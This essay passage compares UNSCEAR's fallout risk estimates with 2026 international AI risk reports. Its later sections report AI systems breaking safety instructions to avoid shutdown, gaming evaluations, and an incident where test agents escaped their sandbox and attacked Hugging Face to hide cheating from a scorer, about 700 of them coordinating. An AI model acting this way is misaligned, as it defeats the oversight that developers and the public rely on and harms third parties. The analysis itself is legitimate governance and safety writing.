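The choice also affected the comparison with natural radiation. UNSCEAR considered four ways to make this comparison and found fault with three. It preferred to calculate how long natural radiation would have to stay at double its normal level to give people the same extra dose. For all tests up to the end of 1962, this period was 9 months for the reproductive organs, 20 for the marrow and 32 for the cells lining the bone. Including all the carbon-14 raises the figure for the reproductive organs to about 29 months.

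### People far from the average

The 1964 report also included more information on people with unusually high doses, about whom governments had sent little data in 1958. Lichen and other Arctic plants retain caesium, reindeer and caribou eat the plants, and some small groups of people ate almost nothing but the meat. A few had more than a hundred times the world average of caesium-137 in their bodies.

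Babies were the other group. The 1958 working paper covered the reproductive organs and the marrow but gave no estimate for the thyroid. When testing resumed, scientists measured iodine-131 more regularly and found that children who drank fresh milk in the northern temperate zone received about 0.1 rad to the thyroid in 1961 and about the same in 1962. In some areas a few hundred kilometres from a test site, the milk contained ten times the average amount of iodine-131.

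### The risk from each unit of dose

The secretariat's leukaemia figure, 1.5 extra cases a year per million people per rem, was a good estimate given the evidence it had. Survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, studied from 1950 to 1958, showed one to two cases a year per million people per rad at doses between about 100 and 900 rad. The result was similar for patients who had received X-rays for a disease of the spine. UNSCEAR's *Report of the United Nations Scientific Committee* (1977) put the total risk of leukaemia at about 20 cases per million people per rad, compared with 22.5 in 1958.

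The estimate then rose, with UNSCEAR (1994) putting the lifetime risk of dying of leukaemia at 1 per cent after a dose of 1 sievert, or 100 per million per rem. The Committee thought that risks measured at high doses should be divided by a small factor, perhaps two, to estimate the risks at low doses. Dividing by two gives about 50 per million per rem, close to the 52 implied by the secretariat's figure if the risk lasts for life.

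The omission of other cancers was more serious. In 1964 the Committee still thought that leukaemia might be the main cancer from radiation, and that the risk of all cancers together was unlikely to be many times greater than the risk of leukaemia. Solid tumours can take decades to appear, and less than twenty years had passed since the bombings. By 1977 the estimate for all fatal cancers was five times the figure for leukaemia. By 1994, when most of the survivors were still alive, the estimated risks after 1 sievert were 11 per cent for solid tumours and 1 per cent for leukaemia.

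So the 1958 scientists overestimated strontium doses and, by concentrating on leukaemia, missed most of the cancers that the linear assumption now implies. The second error was larger. In 1994 the Committee still accepted 5 per cent per sievert as a nominal risk of fatal cancer at low doses. Take the 0.4 mSv from the 1962 report as a rough dose to the whole body, and the same 3 billion people:

0.0004 Sv × 3 billion × 0.05 per Sv = 60,000 deaths

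The secretariat's leukaemia estimates for those tests had ranged from 4,100 to 24,600 cases, depending on diet.

The 1977 report, by contrast, lowered the estimate of genetic harm. It took the doubling dose as about 100 rad, the end of the 1958 range that implied the least harm, partly because the children of the Japanese survivors showed no sign of a lower value. It estimated 185 cases of genetic disease over all generations for every million births, per rad to the parents. The 1958 assumptions gave 100 to 4,000. The 1977 figure is near the bottom of that range, so the secretariat's upper estimates, and Lodge's and Zorin's figures, look far too high.

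### Which ranges held

Burkart gives 545 megatons as the total yield of all atmospheric tests, the last of which took place in October 1980. The Committee used the same total until its 2000 report, when it lowered it to 440 megatons, 189 of them from fission. It also reconstructed the average dose year by year and found a peak of about 0.11 mSv in 1963.

| | 1958 | Later value | Inside the 1958 range? |
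|---|---|---|---|
| Fission energy released | about 100 megatons by the end of 1958, implied by the strontium estimate | 189 megatons, all atmospheric tests | no range given |
| Average time in the stratosphere | 10 years (5 to 14) | 2 years | no |
| Strontium dose to marrow, tests to 1958 | 0.6 to 3.6 mSv | 0.33 mSv | no, below it |
| Carbon-14 dose over all time, tests to 1958 | 0.4 to 0.8 mSv | 0.48 mSv | yes |
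| Highest yearly dose | 0.05 mSv to the reproductive organs if steady testing never ended | 0.11 mSv to the whole body, 1963 | no, above it |
| Leukaemia cases per million people per rem | 22.5 (0 with a threshold, 52 if the risk lasts for life) | 20 in 1977, about 50 in 1994 | yes |
| Dose that doubles the mutation rate | 10 to 100 rem | about 100 rem | yes, at the edge |

The row on the highest yearly dose compares slightly different things, but it shows that in 1963 people received roughly twice the yearly dose that the secretariat had expected even if testing never stopped. The governments had carried out a great deal of testing within 16 months, and debris that stays in the atmosphere for two years delivers its dose much faster than debris that stays for ten.

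### From counting cases to warning against it

The Committee's 1958 report was its first to estimate numbers of cases. The 1962 report dropped these estimates, and from then on the Committee gave only relative risks, such as the comparison with months of natural radiation. In 1964, the Committee called the earlier numbers tentative and highly conjectural, and wrote that many of them rested on assumptions that were hardly justified. The main assumption was that results from large doses received quickly also applied to small doses received slowly.

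The Committee had not concluded that small doses were safe. In the same 1964 report, it took seriously new studies of children whose mothers had been X-rayed during pregnancy. These children developed more leukaemia and other cancers, after doses of probably only a few rad. The Committee admitted that the children might have been unusual in some other way, but the studies cast doubt on a threshold of 50 or 100 rem.

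The Committee also did not move steadily away from case numbers. By 1977 it was publishing a fatal cancer risk of about 1 in 10,000 per rad, with a warning that the risk might be much lower at small doses. It also published collective doses, which are the average dose multiplied by the number of people, and wrote that these could be used to assess harm if the risk per unit of dose was known. Natural radiation gave the world a collective dose of about 300 million man-rad a year, so any reader could multiply this by the risk per rad and get about 30,000 deaths a year.

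Nuclear power releases small amounts of uranium-238 and iodine-129, which last for millions of years, and adding up the doses over all that time gives large totals. The Committee left these totals out because it considered them unrealistic. It calculated that 10 billion people would have to live with the uranium for about 10 million years to receive one man-rad for each megawatt-year of electricity.

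In 1994 UNSCEAR stated that studies of human populations could not detect significant effects at low doses. Its report for 2012 distinguished between attributing cancers to radiation and inferring a risk, which people often confuse. Scientists can attribute an increase in cancer to radiation if they have observed the increase and ruled out other causes. They can infer a risk in advance from a model, whether or not anybody will ever observe it. The Committee advised against estimating the number of cases by multiplying very low doses by large populations when the doses are no higher than natural background.

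That advice rules out the figure of 60,000 deaths above, and most of the secretariat's 1958 table. It is sensible if people are going to read the result as a count of actual deaths, but less satisfactory for a government choosing between two policies, because any risk remains whether or not scientists add it up.

### The low-dose dispute now

The argument about small doses has been hard to settle and remains open. In the 1994 report, leukaemia rose significantly with dose among British nuclear workers, while a smaller American study found slightly fewer cases among exposed workers than expected. Laboratory experiments had shown that a small dose can prompt cells to repair damage from a later, larger one, which might mean that the linear assumption exaggerates the risk. But UNSCEAR found no evidence that this repair response reduced cancer in people and thought it too early to change radiation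 protection because of it.

Larger studies have since strengthened the case for some risk at low doses. Richardson and colleagues reported in the BMJ in 2023 on about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States. Deaths from solid cancers rose by roughly 52 per cent per gray (100 rad), and the rise was, if anything, steeper at low doses. But the workers' doses averaged around 20 milligray, some 25 times the 0.76 mSv in the 1964 table.

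American policy has moved in the opposite direction. On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider its reliance on the linear non-threshold assumption, which the order said lacks a sound scientific basis. The final rules are due by November 2026. A change in the rules would alter what the nuclear industry has to do about small doses without adding any evidence about whether they cause cancer.

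### A committee with fewer bombs to study

After fallout declined, the Committee survived by studying other subjects. It had told the General Assembly in 1963 that it would report fairly often but not every year, and reports followed in 1966, 1969 and 1972. After that the gaps were often four or five years, and the next report after 1994 came in 2000. The introduction to the 2000 report, UNSCEAR's *Report to the General Assembly*, covers work from six sessions.

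In the 1977 report, nuclear explosions took up five of 106 numbered paragraphs. The rest dealt with subjects such as X-rays, nuclear power, uranium mining, air travel, luminous watches, and radon gas in badly ventilated houses. Evidence from fallout still helped scientists estimate the risk, because the inhabitants of two Pacific islands had developed thyroid cancers after exposure to debris from a 1954 test.

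The Committee's membership also grew. In December 1973 the Assembly allowed up to five more members, and West Germany, Indonesia, Peru, Poland and Sudan joined. In December 1986 it invited China to join. The 1955 resolution that created the Committee had barred China's mainland government even from submitting data. Six more countries joined in 2011 and four in 2021, bringing the total to 31.

The Committee's funding did not grow with its membership. Physics Today's *Radiation Assessment at Risk* (2002) describes a committee close to stopping work. Its budget for 2002 and 2003 was $674,000, about half what it had been ten years earlier. The amount for outside consultants, who did much of the reading and drafting, had fallen from $180,000 to $52,000 and then by half. The Committee cancelled its spring meeting and planned only one meeting in two years.

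The scientific secretary, Norman Gentner, blamed the Committee's loss of funding on general cuts at the UN and on the lack of a secretary during the last budget negotiations. Poland's representative, Zbigniew Jaworowski, suspected that the Committee was being punished because its 2000 report had offended people by finding practically no harm from radiation among the population exposed by the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident. The figures fit Gentner's explanation better, since most of the cut in consultants' money had come by the 2000–2001 budget, too early to be a response to the report. But Jaworowski's suspicion shows how vulnerable the Committee was. Its money came through the UN Environment Programme, and one description of their relationship was "benign neglect". In 2007 the UN General Assembly endorsed the Committee's plan to write a longer-term strategy.

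### Fukushima and the question of independence

In May 2013, eleven years after Jaworowski's complaint, the Committee announced that radiation from the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident posed no immediate health risks and that long-term effects were unlikely. Critics accused it of being too reassuring. IPS's *U.N. Downplays Health Effects of Nuclear Radiation* quotes the Australian doctor Helen Caldicott, who called the announcement "ridiculous" and said that many people had already had acute radiation sickness, with nosebleeds, hair loss and nausea.

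That claim is very hard to believe. Even in 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission's figure for nausea was about 100 roentgens, or roughly 1,000 mSv. The Committee estimated that adults in the evacuated districts received less than 10 mSv on average in the first year.

Caldicott's charge about independence actually concerned the World Health Organization. She pointed to its 1959 agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes nuclear power, and called the organization "a handmaiden" to the agency. The Committee was not a party to that agreement. A better criticism would start from the Committee's own rules, under which governments still choose its members. Many of those governments run or support nuclear industries, and agency representatives also attend the Committee's sessions. These facts do not show that the dose estimates were wrong, but they give outsiders good reason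 to want to check them.

The Committee answered its critics mainly by re-examining the evidence. Between 2015 and 2017 it published reviews of newer research, which left its main conclusions unchanged. In a full reassessment in 2021, it found no documented harm to the health of Fukushima residents that could be directly attributed to radiation. Doctors had found many more thyroid cancers in local children than expected, but the Committee thought this was probably the result of screening hundreds of thousands of children with very sensitive ultrasound.

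## How international scientific reports on AI risk are made

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a committee of scientists that assesses artificial intelligence, nearly seventy years after it created UNSCEAR. The panel released a preliminary report in July 2026. A smaller group of governments had already backed the International AI Safety Report, whose first full edition came out in January 2025 and second in February 2026. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, but he formally has the last word only on the Safety Report's text.

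### How the Safety Report is written

The Safety Report began at the AI Safety Summit, which the UK government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Governments there asked for a shared account of the science. The UK government says it commissioned Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award in computing, to chair the work.

Britain still handles much of the report's administration. The UK government (2025) agreed to provide the secretariat until the participating countries find a long-term international host for the report. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list nine secretariat staff from Britain's AI Security Institute and five from Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal. The British Crown owns the report's copyright.

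Other governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel. For the 2026 edition, 29 nations, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated one member (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). These advisers gave "technical feedback only" and did not write the text or vote on it. They are also expected to promote the findings in their own countries, according to *International AI Safety Report*, the UK government's notice listing the members.

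A team of just over 30 people, mostly from universities and research institutes, writes the report. Specialists review the early drafts. A combined draft then goes to the advisory panel, to senior researchers such as the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, and to civil society groups and companies. The companies include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the firms that make the leading systems can comment on the assessment of those systems. The writers decide which comments to accept.

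The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the procedure for disputes. As chair, Bengio first works with the secretariat to bring the advisers to a consensus. If the advisers can't agree, he decides. They then see a near-final draft, and anyone who still disagrees can ask for a footnote or an appendix recording the objection. Bengio also has the final say on the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. British officials published these rules for the first report and wanted a review before any later one. The 2026 edition still gives the chair ultimate responsibility. Its table of contents lists no appendix of dissent, so any recorded objection would have to be in a footnote.

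If one country's adviser thinks a passage on cyberattacks is alarmist and another's thinks it is complacent, Bengio, as chair, can choose the wording that he thinks the evidence supports. The members of the fallout committee had to find a sentence that they could all accept. Bengio's discretion makes it harder for a government to water down a finding, but it also means that no government has agreed to the finding. According to the disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of the supporting governments, any individual writer or even the chair, although he is ultimately responsible for it.

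### Resolution 79/325

The UN panel has a more formal basis. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), its library record of resolution 79/325, shows that the Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. Under the text of the resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025):

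- The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, unlike the members of UNSCEAR, who represented their governments.
- The Secretary-General holds an open call for candidates and recommends 40 names, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve.
- Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality. Members must keep their disclosures up to date.
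- The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Up to twice a year, the co-chairs brief the Assembly and hear governments' views.
- The panel reviews existing research and produces one summary report a year, along with briefs on particular subjects. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

The rule on conflicts of interest has a large gap because the Assembly required members to disclose their interests but did not require anyone to publish the disclosures. Donors' voluntary contributions, by contrast, have to be public. The resolution also has no rule for what happens when a member has a conflict.

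The panel may not study military AI. Diplomats tightened this restriction during the negotiations. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), a draft dated 24 June, stated that "this resolution focuses on" AI in the non-military domain. This wording described only the resolution, so it arguably left the scientists some freedom. By 17 July the draft also limited "the activities of the Panel" to that domain, and the Assembly kept that wording. The panel has since read the limit broadly, leaving out autonomous weapons and treating chemical and biological misuse as outside its mandate wherever the military is involved.

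The resolution also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days for governments and other interested groups. The panel presents its annual report there, but no government has to act on the findings. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations, and the second will be in New York in 2027. The co-chairs of each Dialogue write a summary. The co-chairs of the second will also consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, which will contribute to a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital technology.

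### A report in three months

The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* calls the panel the first global scientific body for assessing AI's impact. The members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chair the panel.

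The members of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI first met in March and had a report ready by July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) states that the members had full discretion over the content and reached "a broad consensus", though no member had to endorse every point. The resolution that set up the panel gives governments no right to approve the text.

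The haste shows in places. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where they presumably meant "unanimous". In the economics chapter, they wrote that about 60 per cent of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. In the executive summary, they gave the year as 1945 and did not mention that the figure was for the United States. These errors are small, but many ministers will read only the summary.

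The panel's procedures are a more serious problem. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel and settled for a vague resolution that left the panel's rules of procedure undefined. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complain that the members did not explain how they chose their priorities, what counted as consensus or how they handled minority views. They also found no published declarations of interest. The panel's own membership list gives each person's country but not their employer, so readers have to look elsewhere to learn who works for an AI company.

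Tucker and colleagues say that none of this is evidence of capture. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so she is hardly hostile to the idea. They usefully compare the panel with other bodies. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable database, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has a standing committee that reviews them confidentially. The UN panel could adopt either system without a new resolution.

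The panel's funding is another concern. It received financial or in-kind support from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder whose money came from the technology industry. The panel named these donors but did not disclose the amounts or any conditions. The resolution required the Secretary-General to find staff within existing resources, which helps explain why the panel needed donors.

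Staffing is also a sensitive subject. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, governments wanted the UN to provide only administrative help, and they wanted the secretariat placed with a wider group of UN agencies rather than in the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. That office nevertheless coordinates the secretariat, with its head as coordinator. As a precaution, the panel used three people from the United Nations University to help with editing and drafting, and they answered to the panel on content.

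### What the two groups found

Bengio and colleagues cover general-purpose AI: systems, such as chatbots, that can do many kinds of task. In 2026 they narrowed their subject to "emerging risks" at the frontier of the technology. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work.

The reports divide the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. The evidence is strongest for harms that are already happening, such as fraud with AI-generated content. Criminals and state-linked groups also use AI in cyberattacks, and in one competition an AI agent (a system that acts with little human oversight) found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. The evidence on biological weapons is weaker. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the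 models would help a novice make such weapons. Those results justify caution, but they do not show that a novice could succeed.

Studies have found no effect of AI on overall employment so far, though demand for early-career workers may be falling in some occupations, such as writing. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models, but most such measures remain voluntary.

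The United Nations panel covers more subjects, and much of its report concerns who benefits from AI. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers, and China has 15 per cent. Mostly in the global South, 118 countries take no part in the main discussions on AI governance. AI serves most of the world's 7,000 languages poorly or not at all. Because of a machine translation error in Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, patients were told that they had received intravenous insecticides instead of antibiotics.

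The panel also describes an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better during practice than students without AI, but worse in a later assessment. A second group, whose chatbot gave hints and guided them through the steps, did 127 per cent better in practice, and the later harm was smaller. The same technology can therefore help or hinder learning, depending on the tool's design.

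Both groups describe an "evidence dilemma". Bengio and colleagues warn that governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early, or leave people exposed if they wait. The UN panel stresses the second danger, that the evidence may arrive too late to be of use.

Agreement between the two groups is weaker confirmation than it might seem. Besides Bengio, at least two members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers on the Safety Report, and the panel cites that report repeatedly.

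### How they write about control and the pace of progress

Loss of human control is probably the most disputed risk in either report. The table compares the two reports' wording on this risk and on the pace of progress.

| | Safety Report, February 2026 | UN panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks" but are improving in relevant areas | The risk "grows significantly" as people give systems more freedom to act |
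| Pace of progress | By 2030 it could slow or plateau, continue at current rates or "accelerate dramatically" | Improvement "has not slowed down and is potentially accelerating" |
| Treatment of uncertainty | Rival possibilities side by side, with evidence gaps in each section | Conditional statements, with a list of evidence gaps at the end |

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". This definition lets them treat whether today's systems could cause loss of control as a factual question, and they conclude that the systems could not. They add that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers might miss a dangerous ability.

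The UN panel uses the term more loosely. It writes that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow instructions, and that some already violate them. Its examples include laboratory cases in which systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. This is compatible with the Safety Report, because a system can disobey in a laboratory and still be easy to switch off. But a minister who read only the UN panel's account could easily conclude that the danger was much closer than the Safety Report suggests.

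The two groups also had different evidence. Bengio and colleagues used research published before December 2025. The UN panel could discuss Anthropic's Mythos model, which in spring 2026 found a 27-year-old flaw in a highly secure operating system. The discovery is evidence of greater ability in cyberattack and defence, but it does not by itself show that anyone is losing control of such a system.

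The panel's main paragraph on control cites no research. Elsewhere, the panel supports its statement that methods of keeping control "remain underdeveloped" with a 2015 paper on corrigibility, the problem of designing an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down. The statement may well be true, but a 2015 paper cannot show what researchers had achieved by 2026.

Tucker and colleagues accuse the panel of smoothing over disagreement. The charge is fairer for loss of control than for economics, where the panel's forecasts range from AI adding less than 1 per cent to productivity over ten years to output rising about tenfold while wages fall sharply. The panel also cites conflicting evidence on jobs. In an American study, employment of young workers in exposed occupations fell by roughly 15 per cent relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect. The panel includes macroeconomics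 and jobs, but not loss of control, in its examples of subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions.

Bengio and colleagues use several projections of AI progress instead of a single prediction. These include four OECD scenarios, ranging from stagnation to faster improvement, and forecasts they developed with the Forecasting Research Institute. They think current trends are consistent with continued improvement to 2030, but that shortages of data or energy could slow progress and AI systems that accelerate AI research could speed it up.

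The UN panel relies more on extrapolation. It cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that continues, the panel writes, agents will "soon" do work that takes programmers days or weeks. A tenfold increase in task length would take about 13 months at the faster rate and about 23 at the slower one. The Safety Report's figures fit the slower rate. The Safety Report found that agents could reliably do some half-hour programming tasks, up from under ten minutes a year before, which implies a doubling time of seven and a half months or less.

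The panel is less careful about the distant future. In its chapter on the science of AI, it lists self-improving agents under "possible" long-term developments, but at the start of the same chapter it describes the field as advancing towards "ultimately, self-improving systems", without saying that this is only a possibility or giving a date.

### How far each group goes on policy

Neither group is allowed to tell governments what to do. Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations, although they explain why several layers of safeguards work better than one. The UN panel comes closer to recommending policy. It writes that agentic AI "demands action" and that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems". It also calls a UN-based forum for continuous discussion "one promising option", a conclusion that favors the UN's own role. These statements are milder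 than a demand for a particular law, but they are hard to call non-prescriptive.

The Secretary-General, António Guterres, was under no such restriction. When he launched the report, his message to governments was "Do not wait" (United Nations, 2026). Anyone who followed the launch would have heard a scientific assessment and a political appeal at the same event, and might not have noticed that they came from different people.

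### Where governments stand

Britain has done the most for the Safety Report. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, stressed prosperity in a foreword, writing that a shared understanding of AI's capabilities would build trust and help people adopt the technology. Ashwini Vaishnaw, a minister in India, which hosted the AI summit of February 2026, also supported the report but stressed equality between countries. He wrote that for India and the global South, safety was closely tied to inclusion and that fair access to computing power and data was essential.

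Twenty-nine nations, including China, nominated an adviser for the 2026 edition. The United States, which had attended the Bletchley summit and is home to most of the leading AI companies, did not, and neither did Russia. Bengio and colleagues list the nominating countries without explaining the American absence. Although the US government did not take part, researchers at American universities helped to write the report and American companies reviewed it.

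The UN panel's membership makes it harder to tell what governments think of the panel. Two Americans, two Chinese and one Russian serve on it in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government. The presence of American members is therefore no evidence that the US government approves of the panel.

Adoption without a vote is also weak evidence of enthusiasm, since a government can have doubts about a resolution and still not ask for a vote. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025), however, presented the consensus as a sign of broad support and of a commitment to shared principles for responsible AI. Spain also supported the panel with funding, as did Germany and Japan.

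Governments kept some influence over the panel's future. The panel has said it will take account of the Global Dialogue's results and is ready to take on new tasks from member states. The Assembly can also reconsider the panel's terms of reference during the review of the Global Digital Compact, in the session that opens in September 2027. By then the panel should have presented its next annual report in New York, and governments will have had a chance to judge its work.

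## What the fallout record suggests for reports on AI risk

Writers on AI governance have borrowed a great deal from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists works that draw lessons from the International Atomic Energy Agency, its safety rules, and the physicist Leó Szilárd's efforts to reduce the danger of nuclear weapons. For scientific assessment, the usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Apparently nobody has published a comparison with UNSCEAR. Any lesson from UNSCEAR is therefore an inference from one case, which can suggest what to look for in an AI report but can't prove that a particular design works.

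### Who holds the evidence

UNSCEAR had no instruments of its own and relied on data from governments, and many of the measurements came from the states testing nuclear weapons. AI assessors depend on developers in much the same way. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* examines the use of AI to automate AI research, which could greatly speed up progress. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the evidence was "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". *When AI builds itself*, from the developer Anthropic, similarly argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, so people need direct evidence from inside the companies.

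In September 2026, Anthropic published measurements of AI's role in its own research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the company's R&D Automation Index, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous). At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning that it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic found from Slack messages and other internal records that its model Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. None of the work it measured reached AL5.

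Outsiders can make little use of this figure because Anthropic itself chose the records, applied the scale and announced the result. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

The share of work that Claude leads also doesn't measure how fast the work gets done. Suppose a project used to take 100 days and Claude now leads the tasks that took 26 of them. If those tasks became instantaneous and nothing else changed, the project would take 74 days, so the company would work about a third faster. If people instead spent as long checking Claude's work as they used to spend doing it, the company would work no faster, even though the index could be the same.

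METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, reviewed the section on automated research in an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February 2026, and did not think the evidence adequately supported the conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey about the use of its model, and METR criticised the sample size, the questions and the framing. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. The index avoids some of the survey's problems because it uses work records, but readers can't check those records.

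Anthropic still deserves some credit for publishing. In 1956 American officials worried that Norwegian snow readings would cause a panic, whereas Anthropic volunteered an alarming number and suggested that its competitors publish comparable ones. But without a common method, two companies could report different levels of automation because they measured it differently, just as two countries could report different levels of fallout because one used gummed film and the other pots.

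An important limit of the comparison with fallout is that most of what a company knows about an unreleased model never leaves the company. Fallout left the testing state's control soon after the explosion, and scientists in Norway and Japan could measure it without anyone's permission. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) answers the objection that AI is only intangible software by pointing out that developing it takes hugely expensive equipment and a lot of energy. Outsiders might use the equipment and energy use to work out that a company was training a large model, much as analysts estimated fission energy from strontium, but they would still not know what the model could do.

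Governments do have one advantage that UNSCEAR lacked. Britain's AI Security Institute says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has studied more than 30 frontier systems itself. The institute also supplies staff to the Safety Report's secretariat, so some of the people who help prepare that report work alongside people who test the models.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of cybersecurity problems called ExploitGym escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July. The comparison with fallout holds fairly well here, because the company that was attacked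 noticed before the company whose agents escaped.

OpenAI then asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that three people worked at OpenAI's premises over a total of six days. OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July and gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning.

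METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce an answer to any task. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could keep it from detecting their cheating. This finding corrected an important mistake in early accounts, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, which described an attempt to steal the answers to the test. About 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

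For anyone assessing the risk of losing control of AI, agents that try to deceive whoever is checking them are more worrying than agents that copy answers. Hugging Face's records could show what the agents did to its systems, but OpenAI had the records of their reasoning, so good measurements from outside OpenAI would not have been enough.

UNSCEAR never had access like METR's. Carlos Romulo suggested in 1955 that the nuclear powers invite its members to watch their tests, but nothing came of it. METR called its arrangement with OpenAI "an excellent precedent" and said that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

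Still, OpenAI decided whether there would be an investigation and which week it would cover. Its own report left out the prompt its researchers gave the agents. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally they could also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

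A METR report of May 2026 on models that four companies were using internally documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* quotes METR's description of the terms, which let each company approve the use of its non-public evidence. This is a reasonable condition for access, but readers can't tell what the companies held back, just as UNSCEAR's readers couldn't tell what governments had withheld.

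Two proposals would give outsiders more access. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its own employees', though they would still be there by invitation. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a US federal agency, like the board that investigates plane crashes, that could compel companies to hand over documents and testify. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes their complaint that, as far as they knew, everyone who examined the Hugging Face incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent".

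An agency like that might improve international reports more than any change in how panels write them, because a panel that reviews existing research can't review what companies never release. But the agency would cover only one country's developers, who would have a strong interest in keeping its powers narrow.

### Units and a background

Fallout scientists disagreed about methods, but those in Moscow and New York measured radioactivity in the same unit, the curie. AI's closest equivalent to a common unit is task length, measured by how long a task takes a skilled person. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time.

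This measure is already nearing its limit. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, which was at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. Other tests have a similar problem. CORE-Bench, for example, asks a model to reproduce the results of a published paper using the paper's code and data. According to Anthropic, models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. By contrast, a pot for collecting fallout from 1954 still worked in 1963, when far more fallout was coming down.

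Even if METR could measure task length perfectly, that would be only the first step in estimating risk. Task length describes what a model can do, much as curies describe how much strontium there is. Fallout scientists still had to estimate how much strontium reached people and how much harm it did.

| | Fallout, 1958 | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How much is there? | Strontium-90 on the ground, in millicuries per square kilometre | Length of task a model can complete |
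| How much reaches people? | Dose to the marrow, in rem | Numbers of users and agents, with no common unit |
| How much harm does each unit do? | 22.5 leukaemia cases per million people per rem, or none below a threshold | No agreed figure |
| What would happen anyway? | Natural background, about 0.1 rem a year | Existing rates of fraud and cyberattack, but nothing comparable for loss of control |

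For fraud and hacking, assessors can ask how much AI adds to what criminals do without it, but loss of control has no existing rate to compare it with. This makes the size of the risk harder to judge. It also rules out the kind of comparison that officials in the 1950s made between fallout and natural background radiation, mainly to make fallout look small.

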